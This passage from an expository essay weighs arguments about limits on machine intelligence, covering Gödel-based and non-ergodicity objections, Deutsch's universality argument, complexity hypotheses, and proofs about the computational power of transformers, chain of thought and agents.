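If Lucas and Penrose are right, no computer can prove exactly what a human can, but a computer might still prove far more of the theorems that people care about. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires better performance across many domains, and Gödel sentences rarely come up in any of them. A programmer can also add an axiom stating that F is consistent, which lets the system prove G immediately. The enlarged system has its own Gödel sentence, but the mathematician can't prove that one without knowing that the enlarged system is consistent.

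### What evidence super-Turing minds would need

Penrose infers that the brain must use a physical process that no Turing machine can simulate. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff suggest that it involves quantum effects inside microtubules, the protein tubes that help give cells their shape.

As with super-Turing networks, no finite set of tests could confirm that the brain uses a non-computable process, so the evidence would have to come from physics. This would require a well-tested theory that contains such a process, and measurements showing that neurons use it despite the heat and noise of a living brain. The process would also have to produce useful answers, not just random digits. No established theory meets the first requirement.

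People show no special talent for the halting problem, either. Turing machines with five states and two symbols are barely larger than the adding machine described earlier. Yet it took until 2024 for an online collaboration, relying on computers, to settle which of them halt when started on a blank tape.

### Landgrebe and Smith on modelling the mind

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith argue that computers run algorithms, algorithms implement mathematical models, and nobody can build an adequate model of human intelligence, so more computing power would not help. They describe themselves as strict materialists and do not appeal to exotic physics. They also grant that representational capacity is not the bottleneck, and say they do not claim that a complex system's dynamics are uncomputable once known.

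They define a complex system as one that evolves, exchanges energy with its surroundings, depends on context and has no stable set of possible states. They count human beings in their social environment as such a system. The formal core of their argument is that complex systems are not ergodic.

A process is ergodic if the average along one path over a long time equals the average over many parallel copies of the process. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate the failure of this condition with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a fair coin multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average over many players grows by 5% a round:

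(1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05

A single player who keeps going will see about as many wins as losses, so wealth changes by a typical factor per round of

√(1.5 × 0.6) = √0.9 ≈ 0.949

which is a loss of about 5%. If many people start with $100 and play 100 rounds, their expected wealth is about $13,000, but the typical player has 52 cents left. Only about 14% of players come out ahead, and a few enormous winners account for the high average.

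Training a machine learning system lowers its average error on a set of examples, and developers use that average to estimate its error on future cases. The estimate is reliable if future cases come from the same probability distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its environment are non-ergodic, so the distribution in use always differs from the training distribution. If they are right, even a very low training error does not guarantee good performance later.

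The gamble shows a gap in this reasoning. It is non-ergodic, but two factors and a fair coin describe it completely, and the distribution of the factors never changes. A program that watched one player for a few hundred rounds could estimate the factors and their probabilities. It could also calculate that a player who stakes only a quarter of their wealth each round multiplies that wealth by 1.125 or 0.9, for a typical gain of about 0.6% a round. So a system can learn from one path of a non-ergodic process and act well in it.

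Landgrebe and Smith warn that the example does not carry over to real complex systems, which they think lack such regularity. But then their argument depends on the absence of learnable patterns, which non-ergodicity does not establish. The lack of a guarantee also does not show that a system will fail. They once made a similar argument about conversation, in which every remark changes the context and the speakers' intentions, but language models now hold long conversations.

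### Would the argument rule out human learning?

A child's experience is also a finite sample of the past, and adults often face situations unlike anything in their childhood. If a shift in distribution made every learner fail, people would fail too. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and that this ability is what they mean by intelligence.

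But hundreds of millions of years of evolution and then years of upbringing also prepare brains, all under earlier conditions. If brains can be shaped entirely by the past and still cope with new situations, then being shaped by the past cannot be what stops a computer from doing so. Landgrebe and Smith need to identify some other difference between brains and computers.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that practical intelligence works below the level of consciousness and that no training data for it could ever exist. This resembles Denning's point about tacit knowledge. However, training requires examples of a skill, not a description of it. Few people can state the rules of their own grammar, yet language models produce mostly correct syntax, as Landgrebe and Smith accept. For physical skills such as balance and grip, a robot can generate examples by trying things out.

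### Must a system predict a brain to match its abilities?

For many tasks, a machine can equal human ability without a model of human behaviour, so the argument is also wrong to assume that it needs one. A chess program beats the world champion without being able to predict the champion's moves, because the rules of chess determine who has won. Similarly, the validity of a proof does not depend on what any mathematician would have written.

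Other tasks, such as negotiating or teaching, do require predicting people. But humans do these tasks with very rough predictions of each other, so a machine would need only somewhat better predictions to match or outperform people.

Landgrebe and Smith believe that intelligent behaviour requires the whole system to function, and they point out that even partial damage or intoxication impairs it. This shows that a brain depends on its parts, but not that every intelligent system needs the same parts. A steam locomotive, for example, stops when its boiler fails, but an electric locomotive runs without a boiler.

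### Their objections to simulating a brain

Landgrebe and Smith also reject the brain-simulation argument. They say that the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle is a conjecture, not a theorem, as Deutsch accepts, and that physics offers only incomplete models, most of which suit artificial or idealised settings. However, the physics of atoms and molecules at body temperature is among the best tested.

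Their more practical objection is that a simulation needs the brain's exact equations and starting state. That means describing roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, plus the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information, and nobody could measure all this. This is a convincing objection to copying a particular person particle by particle. It is weaker against the approximate simulation described earlier, though how much detail that would need is an open empirical question. The objection also concerns what people can obtain, so it does not affect the weakest claim about superintelligence, that a suitable network exists.

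Finally, they argue that even an exact simulation would reproduce only one path of a non-ergodic system and would not predict an open environment. But every living person also follows a single path through life and has no predictive model of the world as a whole. Some people are brilliant scientists despite these limits, and an exact simulation of one of them would have the same ability.

### Deutsch's argument that people are already universal

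Deutsch's objection to superintelligence starts from universality. *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, Siskin's summary of one of Deutsch's talks, lists among his points that AGI is inevitable but very hard, and that AGIs are people. But Deutsch denies that they could be a fundamentally more intelligent kind of person.

In Dwarkesh Podcast's *David Deutsch*, an interview from January 2022, Deutsch argues that a human brain is Turing-complete, so apart from limits on speed and memory, it can run any program that a machine can. In his view, people can remove those limits by adding the same hardware to themselves, which would let them think as fast as any computer someone builds.

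The interview also covers the astronomer Martin Rees's suggestion that other beings might understand concepts that we cannot, much as we understand quantum mechanics and apes do not. Deutsch replies that any special brain part required for such a concept could only be another computer. It would exchange electrical and chemical signals with the rest of the brain, so an artificial device that sent the same signals would do the same job. People fitted with the device would then have the concept.

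Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes three forms, and Deutsch's argument conflicts with at most one of them:

| Form | What it means | Does Deutsch's argument exclude it? |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A system that can do everything a human mind can, but much faster | No |
| Collective | Many minds organised so that together they far outperform any existing group or system | No |
| Quality | A system at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter | Only if "smarter" means having concepts that people could never acquire |

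Speed alone can make an overwhelming difference. Suppose a chess program examines 100 million positions a second. A person with a pencil, enough paper and the program's code could in principle work out the same moves, but at one position a second, without breaks, they would need more than three years to reproduce one second of the program's work. The person and the program have the same range, in Deutsch's sense, but the person would lose every game played against a clock. The simulated institute described earlier likewise differs from existing research groups only in speed and organisation.

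Memory can matter just as much. In the LessWrong discussion *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, one commenter argues that finite memory limits the theories a mind can hold, so that a difference in the amount of memory becomes a difference in kind. The commenter adds that people cannot wipe and reload their brains, which may leave them with some fixed habits of thought. Pencil and paper extend a person's memory, but someone can follow a million steps on paper without understanding what they achieve. Deutsch's conclusion requires that people could *understand* whatever a machine understands, but Turing completeness guarantees only that they could carry out its steps.

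His answer is that people can add hardware. They may be able to one day, though the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, doubted that human speed and memory are so easy to expand. A person who thought a million times faster would be superintelligent by Bostrom's definition, so he in effect accepts that superintelligence is possible and disputes only who will have it.

Deutsch's own account of human differences also allows for machines that outperform people. Patel pointed out that more than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level in a literacy survey, and asked whether they could learn quantum computing. Deutsch said they could, and attributed such differences mostly to "software", such as knowledge, culture and interests. If so, two universal minds with similar hardware can differ as much as a physicist and someone who cannot total a bank deposit slip. A machine with better software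 than any physicist has could then outperform the best human minds without having a new kind of intelligence.

Deutsch also expects AI to arrive in a sudden "jump to universality", according to a passage quoted in *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*. He does not think gradual improvement at imitating people will lead to it. This claim about how people will create AGI does not follow from universal machines all having the same range.

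### Limits that apply to every computer

No superintelligence running on a computer can solve the halting problem. Unless Lucas and Penrose are right, people can't solve it either, so this limit gives no reason to think that machines can't exceed human minds.

The presumed difficulty of NP problems is another shared limit. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in polynomial time, and in P if it can also find the answer that quickly. A standard example in NP is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a long list of conditions such as "x or y or not z". Checking one choice is easy, but there are 2ⁿ of them, or about 10³⁰ for 100 variables.

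Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that no polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT exists. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch gives two main reasons: many people have looked for such an algorithm and failed, and if one existed, every problem in NP could be solved in polynomial time. He finds the second more compelling, though neither is a proof.

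If P ≠ NP, no algorithm can solve every case of an NP-hard problem efficiently as the problem grows, but some large cases can still be solved. Finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities is NP-hard, yet in 2006 researchers computed an optimal tour through 85,900 points, which no unaided person could do. A superintelligence needs to outperform people only on the cases that arise, and people have no known way to solve every case efficiently either.

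### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

For 27 years, many researchers assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which is stronger than P ≠ NP. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed it in 1999. ETH held that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case. The strong version, SETH, held that the time required gets arbitrarily close to 2ⁿ as each condition is allowed to contain more variables.

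Both are false. As Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI announced an algorithm in October 2026 whose running time is essentially 2 to the power of

C · n · log log n / √(log n)

for some constant C. As n grows, this exponent becomes smaller than any fixed fraction of n. Anthropic released a refutation of its own within days. By late November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had an elementary proof of 18 pages, as Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reported.

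The improvement grows very slowly with input size. With C = 1 and logarithms to base 2, the exponent is still 0.97n for a million variables and 0.66n for 2¹⁰⁰ variables. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm only does exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses; for comparison, the observable universe has fewer than 2²⁷⁰ atoms. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) reduces the input size at which Anthropic's version becomes faster than brute force.

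P versus NP remains open, and Fortnow notes that the result gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, whose best algorithms still take about 2ⁿ steps. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, derive weaker forms of many ETH-based lower bounds by assuming the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990 instead. This hypothesis rules out running times such as 2^(L^0.99) for formulas of length L, which the new algorithms do not reach. If it is true, deciding whether three colours are enough for a network of n points still takes nearly exponential time.

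Besides ETH, two other hypotheses have been refuted. The 3SUM hypothesis held that finding three numbers in a list of n that add up to zero takes about n² steps, and the APSP hypothesis held that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n points takes about n³. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Williams, 2026) refuted both with algorithms that take about n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps. In a draft from two years earlier, Gasarch had cited many failed attempts to find a faster algorithm as a reason to believe the 3SUM hypothesis, but regretted that it had nothing like the second reason for P ≠ NP. Decades of such failures now look like weaker evidence that no faster algorithm exists.

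*A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm behind the refutation on October 16, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. A week earlier, Landgrebe and Smith had predicted that machines would be unable to cope with token sequences absent from their training material. Nobody had solved the problem before, so the model's training material could not have contained a solution.

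### Which claimed limits on AI fall with it

Several published limits on AI, mainly on the speed of transformers, relied on the refuted hypotheses. Attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the computation. *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (2022) used SETH to argue that no method can do much better without losing accuracy. Because SETH is false, that argument no longer holds.

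The conclusion may still be true. Another argument for it uses the orthogonal vectors problem, which asks whether some pair among n lists of 0s and 1s has no 1 in the same position. The hypothesis that this takes about n² steps followed from SETH, but it can be true even if SETH is false. Huang and Chen (2026) explain in *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* that this hypothesis implies attention needs nearly quadratic time if the number of dimensions, d, grows with the length of the text. For fixed d, they give faster algorithms, which take time almost proportional to n for two or three dimensions and about n^(4/3) for four or five. For 128 dimensions, a common size in real transformers, their formula gives about n^1.97, so the speedup nearly disappears.

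*Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers* (2024) similarly claimed that there are many document-comparison tasks that no faster replacement for attention can perform. It too assumed popular hardness conjectures, so its conclusion is only as secure as the ones that have not been refuted. Even a proven quadratic limit would not cap intelligence, though it would mean that processing long texts takes a lot of computation.

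Limits on learning often rest on assumptions other than ETH. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (2026) concerns functions of N bits that depend on only a few of them. If the number of relevant bits grows even slightly faster than log log N · log log log N, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn all such functions from examples. The proof assumes that learning with errors, a problem about noisy linear equations, is hard, and the refutation of ETH does not affect that assumption. It also does not refute the claim that learning human-like AI is intractable, because that claim relies on a form of P ≠ NP.

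## Whether the proofs apply to real transformers and agents

Siegelmann and Sontag's Turing-completeness theorem applies to recurrent networks that store numbers with unlimited precision. Today's language models are transformers, which typically store numbers in 16 bits or fewer and read a limited stretch of text at a time. Since 2019, theorists have published proofs that transformers are Turing-complete and proofs that they are not. The two sets of proofs are consistent because they make different assumptions about what may grow as the input gets longer.

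### One pass through the layers

A transformer that must answer a yes-or-no question with its next token makes a single pass through its layers. Each layer processes all positions of the text at once, so a longer text makes the computation wider but no deeper.

Complexity theorists have a class for computations of this shape. TC⁰ contains the yes-or-no functions that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can compute with threshold gates, which output 1 if at least k of their inputs are 1. Such circuits can do more than one might expect. To decide whether an odd number of bits are 1, let Tₖ be the output of a gate that checks for at least k ones. The sum

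T₁ − T₂ + T₃ − T₄ + …

is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. All these gates work at the same time, so the depth does not depend on the number of bits.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that one pass through a transformer computes only functions in TC⁰, provided that the numbers inside it have on the order of log n bits for a text of n tokens. That is about enough bits to identify any position in the text, for example 17 bits for 128,000 tokens. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, by Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, describes a further problem when the number of bits is fixed. If a transformer spreads its attention evenly over a long enough text, each token's share rounds to zero.

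Nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than P, but most complexity theorists believe it. If they are right, no transformer can solve every system of linear equations in one pass, or decide for every grammar and every string whether the grammar generates the string. Nor can a transformer solve every planning problem in one pass, where planning means finding a series of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal, and this limit holds without any unproven assumption. Logarithmic memory is enough for everything in Merrill and Sabharwal's version of TC⁰. General planning is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with polynomial memory, and theorists have proved that some of those problems need more than logarithmic memory.

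The theorem rules out exact solutions for all sufficiently long inputs, so a transformer may still solve short cases easily. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any architecture as parallel as the transformer has similar limits. Parallel processing makes training on huge amounts of text practical, so there may be a trade-off between how fast a network trains and how deep a computation it can do in one pass.

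### Why chain of thought lifts the limit

The theorem does not cover a model that reads its own output, so it does not apply to a model that uses chain of thought. Chain of thought is intermediate text that a model writes and then reads before it gives its answer.

Suppose five cups stand in a row and someone keeps swapping two of them. A circuit of fixed depth probably cannot track a given cup through an unlimited number of swaps, because nobody has found a way to combine the swaps in parallel without adding layers. A transformer that writes down the arrangement after every swap only has to work out one swap at a time. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) reports an experiment on a mathematical version of this task, in which transformers had to combine a series of rearrangements of five objects. Without a chain of thought, accuracy was mostly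 about 20%, the same as guessing among five answers.

The same paper proves that a transformer of fixed depth and fixed precision can imitate any circuit with T gates by writing T tokens, one for the output of each gate. T can be as large as any polynomial in the input's length. A value deep inside the circuit would normally need many layers to compute, but once the model has written a value down, it re-enters at the bottom layer as input, so the model only has to compute one gate at a time.

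*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), also by Merrill and Sabharwal, shows how a transformer's computational power grows with the length of its chain of thought. If the number of steps is logarithmic in the input length, the transformer can still solve only problems that need at most logarithmic memory. With a polynomial number of steps, it can solve exactly the problems in P, those solvable in polynomial time.

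A language model can do more computation on a harder question by writing more tokens before it answers. If it writes 10,000 tokens first, it makes 10,000 passes instead of one. These results therefore answer the common objection that language models cannot solve hard problems because they do the same computation for every token, however hard the question. The objection is correct for a model that must answer at once. The computation per token does grow with the length of the text, because attention covers all of it, but the depth is fixed. A problem that requires exponentially many steps still requires exponentially many tokens, though an ordinary computer would also need exponentially many steps to solve it.

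### Proofs of Turing completeness

Transformers can be Turing-complete if the chain can be as long as necessary. Jorge Pérez and colleagues first proved this in 2019 and gave a fuller proof in 2021. Their transformer writes one token for each step of a Turing machine, recording the symbol written, the direction of the move and the new state. The tape isn't stored, so the transformer has to work out the scanned symbol from these tokens.

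The adding machine from the first section shows how this can work. When it adds 1 and 2, its first four moves are right, right, right and left. To prepare the fifth step, one attention operation averages these moves, counting right as +1 and left as −1, and gets ½. Multiplying by the four steps taken gives 2, so the head is two squares to the right of where it started. Another attention operation finds the latest step that wrote on that square, which is the third. That step wrote a 1, so the head now reads 1, although the original input had a 0 there.

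After t steps, the averages for neighbouring squares differ by 1/t. The network therefore needs about log₂ t bits to tell them apart, or 20 bits for a million steps. A common 16-bit format, bfloat16, keeps only eight significant bits.

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, constructed a single transformer that runs whatever program its prompt contains. The program uses two tapes and a few instructions: move left or right, write 0 or 1, jump to another instruction if the scanned symbol is a specified value (0 or 1), and halt. If a Turing machine needs t steps to compute a function, the transformer needs on the order of t log t tokens. As with the universal recurrent network described earlier, all the information about the function is in the input rather than the weights.

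Both proofs use hardmax attention, which puts all the weight on the highest-scoring token, or splits it equally between tied tokens. Real transformers use softmax, which makes each token's weight proportional to e raised to its score. If one token scores 10 points higher than every other token, softmax gives it 96% of the weight in a text of 1,000 tokens but only 2% in a text of a million. Looking up a single past step therefore becomes unreliable as the log grows.

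*Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of these lookups by counting tokens. Its transformer imitates a counter machine, a finite program with a few counters that it can raise, lower and compare with zero. Marvin Minsky showed in 1961 that such machines are Turing-complete. To check whether a text contains an even number of a's, for example, the transformer writes markers that each stand for two a's. It writes another marker as long as the number of a's minus twice the number of markers is positive. It accepts if this difference reaches zero and rejects if it becomes negative.

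Counting alone loses the order of the letters, so it cannot recognise palindromes. Jiang and colleagues restored the order with a position encoding that gives the network information about the tokens' relative positions. The method is extremely slow because the transformer pads the text with dummy tokens until its length in binary encodes where each letter occurs. An input of 100 letters needs more than 2¹⁰¹ tokens, or about 2.5 × 10³⁰. The proof also multiplies all attention scores by log n so that attention gets sharper as the text gets longer.

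In more practical experiments in the same paper, Jiang and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on five arithmetic tasks, such as recognising prime numbers and checking multiplications. Training inputs had up to 100 tokens and test inputs up to 300. When a number n was written as n copies of a letter, accuracy was at least 99.7% at every length. With binary numbers and the special position encoding, it was 100%. With binary numbers and no position encoding, it ranged from 64% to 95% at lengths seen in training and fell below 1% on longer inputs. The theory correctly predicted which versions would stay accurate on longer inputs, but the experiments covered only five tasks and inputs up to three times the training length.

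Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, keep softmax and low precision but let the network's depth and width grow with the logarithm of the number of steps. Every number inside their hardmax version is −1, 0 or 1. Switching to softmax introduces small errors, which extra units correct by pushing each value back to the nearest of the three. They calculate that bfloat16 is precise enough for this construction for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens.

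### The context window as a queue

Li and Wang keep the precision and the number of weights fixed and let only the context window grow. Their transformer simulates a Post machine, which is a finite program with a queue. At each step, the machine removes the symbol at the front of the queue and adds a symbol at the back.

The Post machine imitates a Turing machine by holding the tape in its queue as a ring, with the scanned square at the front. If the Turing machine replaces a with b and moves right, the Post machine removes a from the front and adds b at the back. Moving left is slow, because nearly the whole queue has to pass the front before the square to the left gets there. Simulating t steps of a Turing machine that uses s squares therefore takes on the order of t × s Post machine steps. A later construction, with more attention heads and layers, reduces the factor s to as small a power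 of s as desired.

A context window of s tokens already behaves like a queue of fixed length, since each new token pushes out the oldest. In Li and Wang's construction, each token stands for a symbol together with the program's current state. The transformer produces the next token as follows:

1. The position encoding marks the newest token with a 1, the oldest with a 2 and all the others with a 0.
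2. The attention head uses these marks as scores, so hardmax puts all the weight on the oldest token and copies its symbol.
3. A skip connection carries the state over from the newest token.
4. The feedforward network applies the program's rule for that symbol and state, and the result is the new token.

One layer with one attention head is enough. A longer window changes only the position of the mark 2, and every weight stays the same.

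Their main theorem is that, for inputs of length n, a transformer with fixed weights and a window proportional to s(n) can solve exactly the yes-or-no problems that a Turing machine can solve with memory proportional to s(n), provided the window is at least as long as the input. The construction above shows that the transformer can solve every problem the Turing machine can. The converse holds because a Turing machine can simulate the transformer by keeping the last s(n) tokens on its tape and repeatedly calculating the next token and erasing the oldest, which only takes memory proportional to s(n).

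Earlier proofs needed a context window long enough for the entire chain of thought, so the window had to grow with the running time. Li and Wang show that it only has to grow with the memory the computation uses, which can grow far more slowly. Checking every possible solution of a 3-SAT problem with 100 variables takes up to about 10³⁰ attempts, but only requires storing the problem and the current attempt. A window of a few thousand tokens could hold both, although the search would still take far too long to run. With windows of polynomial length, a transformer can solve every problem that needs only polynomial memory, including general versions of the puzzle game Sokoban.

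The proofs have different requirements. Here, n is the length of the input, t is the number of steps the Turing machine takes, and s is the number of tape squares it uses. The entries for precision and tokens give only the order of growth.

| Proof | Attention | Bits per number | What else grows | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez and colleagues | hardmax | log (n + t) | window | t |
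| Qiu and colleagues | hardmax | log (n + t) | window | t log t |
| Jiang and colleagues | softmax, with scores multiplied by log n | t | window | exponential in t |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | softmax | log log t | window, depth and width | t |
| Li and Wang | hardmax | fixed | window | t × s |

### Fixed systems and scaling families

The window grows in every row of that table. In *Position*, Cui, Wei and He (2026) argue that such proofs therefore do not establish that any real language model is Turing-complete. They distinguish a fixed system (one trained model that handles inputs of every length with the same weights, precision and window) from a scaling family (a series of models that grow as inputs get longer). All the proofs they classify as scaling families let the window grow, and only two keep the precision constant.

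Cui and colleagues compare transformers to circuits. If a Turing machine can solve a problem in T(n) steps, then for each input length n there is a circuit that solves it with at most on the order of T(n)² gates. This doesn't make any single circuit Turing-complete, because each one handles inputs of only one length. They argue that, in the same way, a family of ever larger transformers doesn't make any single transformer Turing-complete.

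The comparison is a little unfair to Li and Wang, since circuits for different lengths may have nothing in common, while Li and Wang's transformers share all their weights. Many theorists also avoid the problem by not counting context length as a property of the model. In their survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) treat a transformer as able to read inputs of any length, as a finite automaton can. They call this a useful abstraction, while noting that real windows have a fixed limit, such as 256,000 tokens. Li and Wang's theorem is about one transformer under this convention, but about many under Cui and colleagues'. Both sides accept the mathematics but disagree about what to call a model.

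When the text no longer fits in the transformer's context window, some other part of the system must decide which tokens the transformer sees at each step. Cui and colleagues call this part the context manager, and argue that it affects the system's computational power more than the transformer does.

### Schuurmans's tests on real models

Two constructions extend the system around a transformer without changing the transformer itself. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B to an external memory it could read and write. With a specific set of prompts and no change to the model's weights, the combined system simulated a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols.

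Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, removed the separate memory. In their scheme, the model reads the front of a long string, adds one or two tokens to the end, and moves one token forward. This matches a classical model of computation called a Lag system. They found a universal Lag system with 2,027 rules, then wrote a single system prompt under which gemini-1.5-pro-001 applied every rule correctly.

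Testing each rule once is enough to cover computations of any length. Each step depends only on the few tokens at the front, and the model always picked its most probable output, so it should respond to the same tokens the same way each time. But over a long run, even a rare hardware or rounding error would make the result wrong.

These tests show that a language model can act as the processor of a general-purpose computer. They are weak evidence of intelligence, because a table with 2,027 rows could do the same job. The computation relied on the model's ability to follow the prompt and used none of its knowledge about the world.

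### How the handling of old text changes the system's power

Cui and colleagues compared several ways to handle text outside a window of fixed length:

| What the system does | What it can compute |
|---|---|
| Replaces the contents of a full window with a short summary | at most what a finite automaton can |
| Reads the front of the text, deletes one token there and adds at most one at the far end | exactly what a Turing machine can with memory proportional to the input's length |
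| Does the same but may add two tokens at a time | what a Turing machine can |
| Reads and writes an external memory | what a Turing machine can |

Summarizing is weak because the system loses whatever the summary omits. Suppose a system reads two long documents in turn and must decide whether they are identical. When it starts the second, it retains only what its window holds about the first. A summary of 2,000 tokens, with a vocabulary of 50,000, holds at most about 31,000 bits. There are more possible documents than possible window contents, so two different documents, A and B, must leave the window in the same state. The system then gives the same answer for A followed by A as for B followed by A, and one of those answers is wrong. By the same reasoning, such a system cannot check the addition of arbitrarily long numbers.

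In the second scheme, each step deletes a token for every one it adds, so the text never outgrows the input. This limits the memory, but the system eventually reads every token it adds, because each one reaches the front of the text. Even a window of two tokens is enough. If the system may add two tokens at a time, the text can grow without limit. An ordinary chatbot with a sliding window instead continues from the most recent tokens and never returns to older text.

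Cui and colleagues also point out that a powerful enough context manager makes the result trivial. If it can run Python programs, the whole system is Turing-complete whatever the transformer does. Many current agents can run code and save files, so the limit on summarizing does not apply to them as whole systems. But their Turing completeness then comes from the computer they use, so we can't infer anything about the network from it.

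What an agent can compute also depends on how it organises its work. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (Viriyasuthee, 2026) analyses agents that split a task into subtasks, such as those built on ReAct, a common design in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools. If each task has a limited number of subtasks and the agent cannot revise or look up earlier results, it is equivalent to a finite automaton with a single stack, which is weaker than a Turing machine. Agents that can rewrite their notes are Turing-complete. Looking up earlier results also makes an agent faster. Each Fibonacci number is the sum of the two before it, and calculating the 40th takes more than 300 million nested subtasks without lookup, but only about 40 with it. Real agents often keep more of their history than the single-stack model allows, so its limits don't apply to everything that people call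 ReAct.

### Long reasoning with a limited memory

Finite automata can still do a lot of reasoning. Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers to solve Sudoku puzzles using a standard trial-and-error search algorithm. Some models wrote one continuous chain of thought. Others wrote in segments of 512 tokens, summarized the search so far after each segment, and continued from the summary alone.

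With six layers, the models that used summaries learned the algorithm well. Models of the same size without summaries did badly on puzzles that needed around 16,000 tokens, even after training on puzzles of that length. Adding two layers solved the problem, but raising the precision from 16 to 32 bits made almost no difference. This result fits better with Brösamle and Eckstein's theorem, in which the network's size can grow, than with earlier proofs in which the precision can grow.

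A larger model with summaries, trained only on puzzles that needed at most 4,096 tokens, solved 99.96% of 10,000 randomly chosen test puzzles. It also solved 92 of the 100 hardest, each of which took between one and nine million tokens. If any wrong token ruins a solution and errors are independent, the 92% success rate implies fewer than one error in about 12 million tokens.

The search has to remember at most one partly filled grid and its list of guesses at a time, so a finite automaton is enough for Sudokus of any difficulty. The summaries contain everything the algorithm needs. Few tasks outside mathematics and programming come with such a precise list of what to remember.

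### Qiao and colleagues' limits on a single transformer

Qiao and colleagues studied one fixed transformer that has an unlimited context window and can write a chain of thought. With fixed precision, it fails at arithmetic on long enough inputs. For example, as the sum 1 + 1 + ... + 1 gets longer, rounding makes the position encodings repeat and turns small attention weights into zeros, so the transformer eventually gives the same answer to two sums with different numbers of ones.

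They then allowed unlimited precision. For a transformer with L layers, changing one token before the last in a text of n tokens changes the final scores by at most

C · (ln n)ᴸ⁻¹ / n

where C depends on the transformer. Softmax gives one token among n a weight of at most the order of 1/n in the first layer, and each further layer adds a factor of ln n. The bound shrinks towards zero as n grows.

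Suppose the transformer always scores its first choice for the next token above its second by at least some fixed margin. Then changing one digit in a very long sum has too little effect to change the first token of the chain of thought. The same is true of each later token, so the transformer gives both sums the same answer even though their totals differ.

This is consistent with Jiang and colleagues' proof that softmax transformers are Turing-complete. Their transformer multiplies attention scores by log n, which keeps a single token's weight from shrinking toward zero, while Qiao and colleagues' transformer does not. Hardmax attention, which Qiu and colleagues use, also prevents this shrinking.

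The length at which fading matters depends on how far a token's attention score exceeds the others. A token that leads by 10 points drops below half the attention weight at about 22,000 tokens, which is well within current context windows. With a lead of 30 points, this takes about 10¹³ tokens, so the theorem might never matter in practice. The bound alone does not show which case is closer to a trained model.

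A third theorem doesn't require a margin. It shows that training produces a suitable transformer with probability zero if the number of acceptable chains of thought grows slowly enough with the input's length. The theorem also assumes that training spreads the weights over a continuous range, so that no exact setting has a positive probability. Qiao and colleagues call this clearly reasonable, but real weights have finitely many bits and so only finitely many possible values. Their fixed-precision theorem is therefore the relevant one for real models. They leave open whether transformers of the kind they study could be Turing-complete with unlimited precision and no further conditions.

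They also proved that agents do not have these limits. Their agent has a transformer that chooses the next action, another that carries it out, a memory of unlimited size, and simple tools for moving text between them. Each cycle performs one step of a Turing machine, so the transformers only handle small, local tasks. A single transformer with suitable prompts can do both jobs.

An experiment tested the idea by giving three language models 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operations. In one condition, the model had to solve the whole expression in a single response, with written reasoning if it wished. In the other, the model worked as an agent, choosing and calculating one operation at a time, and a tool wrote each result back into the expression. At 30 operations, the agents' accuracy was higher by 23 percentage points for Llama3.1-8B, 18 for Qwen3-8B and 35 for GLM4.5-air. On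 short expressions, the agents sometimes did no better or did worse, since one wrong step in a longer procedure can make the final answer wrong.

The paper breaks down the errors for GLM4.5-air:

| | Single response | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical errors | 341 | 126 |
| Wrong format or cut-off output | 11 | 90 |
| Overall accuracy | 72.9% | 83.4% |

The experiment supports the advice to break long calculations into steps, but it does not test the theorem. An expression with 30 operations fits easily into any of these models' context windows, so neither a lack of memory nor the fading of attention over very long texts explains the failures. With the tools, the agent also did not have to copy the rest of the expression correctly each time, which may explain part of its advantage.

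### The comparison with a laptop

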